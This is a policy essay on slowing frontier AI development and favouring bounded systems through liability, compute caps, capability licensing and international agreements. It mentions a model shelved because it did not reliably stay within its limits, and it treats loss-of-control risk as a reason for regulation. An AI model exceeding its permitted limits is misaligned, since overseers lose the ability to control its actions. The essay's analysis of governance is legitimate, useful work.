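OpenAI came closest to Bagiński and Shovelain's standard when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a system that didn't reliably stay within its limits. But a company can meet that standard by making a general agent more obedient, without removing any of its abilities. Microsoft AI's stated aim of building superintelligence that solves particular problems is closer to choosing bounded systems, though the company has not defined the limits.

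A slowdown could still help developers switch to bounded systems, because it would give researchers time to find out whether they can confine a system's abilities. Developers who had a useful bounded system would also lose less by delaying an unbounded one.

### How much time would restraint gain?

If the leading companies refuse to build a dangerous system, the time gained depends on how far behind the next developers are. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimated in his November essay that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. That helps explain why Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", although it is short compared with the time safety research usually takes.

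If every American laboratory stopped just short of a dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers continued at their present pace, the Chinese developers would reach the same level within about a year, by Amodei's figures. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so the number of developers who would need persuading could then grow from a handful to thousands.

The lag behind the frontier can change. Followers will slow down when the leaders do if they progress partly by copying what leaders publish or by training on answers from the leaders' models, but they may continue at the same speed if they no longer need this help. The lag can also differ between skills, so a general estimate may overstate how long it will take for a widely available model to become dangerous at, say, hacking. Amodei is also not a neutral source, since his company competes with the Chinese developers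 and he supports restrictions on them.

He would lengthen the lag by combining domestic rules with export controls on advanced chips and limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres. In the race model, a bigger lead lets the leader be safer only if enmity rises by a smaller proportion than the lead. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 can choose a safety level of 0.4. If controls increase the lead to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.75, the safety level is still 0.4. The model can't predict how much resentment export controls would cause, but it shows why a policy for gaining time could fail to make anyone more careful.

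### Making harm more expensive

Since persuasion gains only limited time, several writers want governments to change developers' incentives. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so their developers would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody had been careless. A safe harbour would exempt more limited and controllable systems from this rule.

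Strict liability alone wouldn't change the choice of the developer that can earn $130 million a year from an unrestricted system or $100 million from a restricted one. The unrestricted system has a 1% annual chance of doing $10 billion of damage, but a company with $1 billion of assets can't pay for most of that. If the law also required insurance for the full $10 billion, the premium would be at least $100 million a year. The unrestricted system would then earn no more than $30 million, and the developer would choose the restricted one.

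Amodei supports a weaker form of liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. This standard rewards a developer for being careful with whatever it builds. Aguirre's rule also rewards the developer for building a bounded system instead, so it would do more to encourage bounded AI.

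Neither rule works well for the largest disasters. No insurer could cover the loss of most of humanity, and nobody would be left to bring a claim. Liability also does little to deter an anonymous group running an open-weight model, or a developer in a country whose courts ignore the claim. It would most affect the behaviour of large companies facing harms that are serious but survivable.

### Limiting computing power or licensing capabilities

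Aguirre also wants governments to count the computing power that AI developers use and set hard caps on it. One cap would apply to training and another to operation, to keep systems from being too powerful or too fast. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, and he thinks the chips could enforce the caps with security features like those in modern phones.

A cap on training would hardly affect a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which needed far less computing power than a large language model. The cap could therefore push developers towards bounded systems without a regulator having to judge each system's capability profile. A cap on operation addresses Shimi's concern that people can't stop a system that acts too quickly for them to follow.

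But computing power is only a proxy for danger. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If they halved the requirement every year, after three years a developer could stay within a fixed cap and still train a model that would have needed eight times the cap at the start. The cap would have to fall to keep the same level of capability out of reach, and the supply of older chips might eventually be enough to build a dangerous system.

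Amodei would rather license models by capability. According to Diario TI, he wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop development beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values for them. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so as models improve, regulators would have to keep checking whether systems from outside that group had become dangerous.

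Testing capabilities measures the danger more directly than counting chips, but tests can miss abilities, and companies may learn to follow the wording of the rules without serving their purpose. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He also worries that required tests would have no consequences. Amodei's proposed power to block training would help with this if regulators were willing to use it.

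Bagiński and Shovelain suggest a form of licensing that would favour bounded systems more clearly. For high-risk uses such as medical research, the law could require developers to specify the system's domain, the capabilities it lacks, its safety measures and how they would keep it within that domain. A developer of an unbounded general agent couldn't honestly complete this specification. Under Amodei's plan, the same agent might get a licence if its safeguards were good enough.

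Critics object to giving anyone this much power over AI development. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei devotes many pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. Others accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it would shape rules to protect itself from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, replies that business loses influence over an issue as that issue becomes more politically important. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with the calls to slow down, though his company sells hardware for AI development and would lose orders in a slowdown.

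The critics' concern about large companies writing their own rules is reasonable, but a private agreement between those companies has similar problems. If competitors agreed to slow down, authorities might treat them as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law that applied to everyone would remove that doubt and would also cover companies that had not been persuaded.

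### Agreements between countries

A national law doesn't bind foreign developers. Aguirre thinks lasting limits will need international agreements based on countries' own interests, as nuclear arms control does now. He notes that governments have also set limits on space weapons, environmentally destructive processes and the genetic engineering of humans.

Aguirre's examples show that countries can agree not to do something they are able to do. But companies did not expect vast profits from most of these activities, whereas he says AI companies hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output. Environmentally destructive processes are a closer match to AI, since businesses profited from them. An agreement to stop using a process is easier to accept when a good substitute exists, so good bounded systems would make an AI agreement easier to reach, even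 if they couldn't replace the agreement.

So far, the United States and China have taken only a small step towards cooperation. Amodei welcomes the White House's effort to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't restrict what either builds. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing discoveries would be hard to combine with the export controls that Amodei wants to keep.

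Countries would also need to check that others were complying. Inspectors could look for large data centres, track sales of advanced chips and compare a developer's reported computing power with its electricity use. To verify that a system was bounded, they would have to test its abilities and examine the tools connected to it, and the developer could change either after they left. Countries may therefore find it easier to agree on a limit to computing power than on a list of forbidden capabilities, even though the list would describe the danger more accurately.
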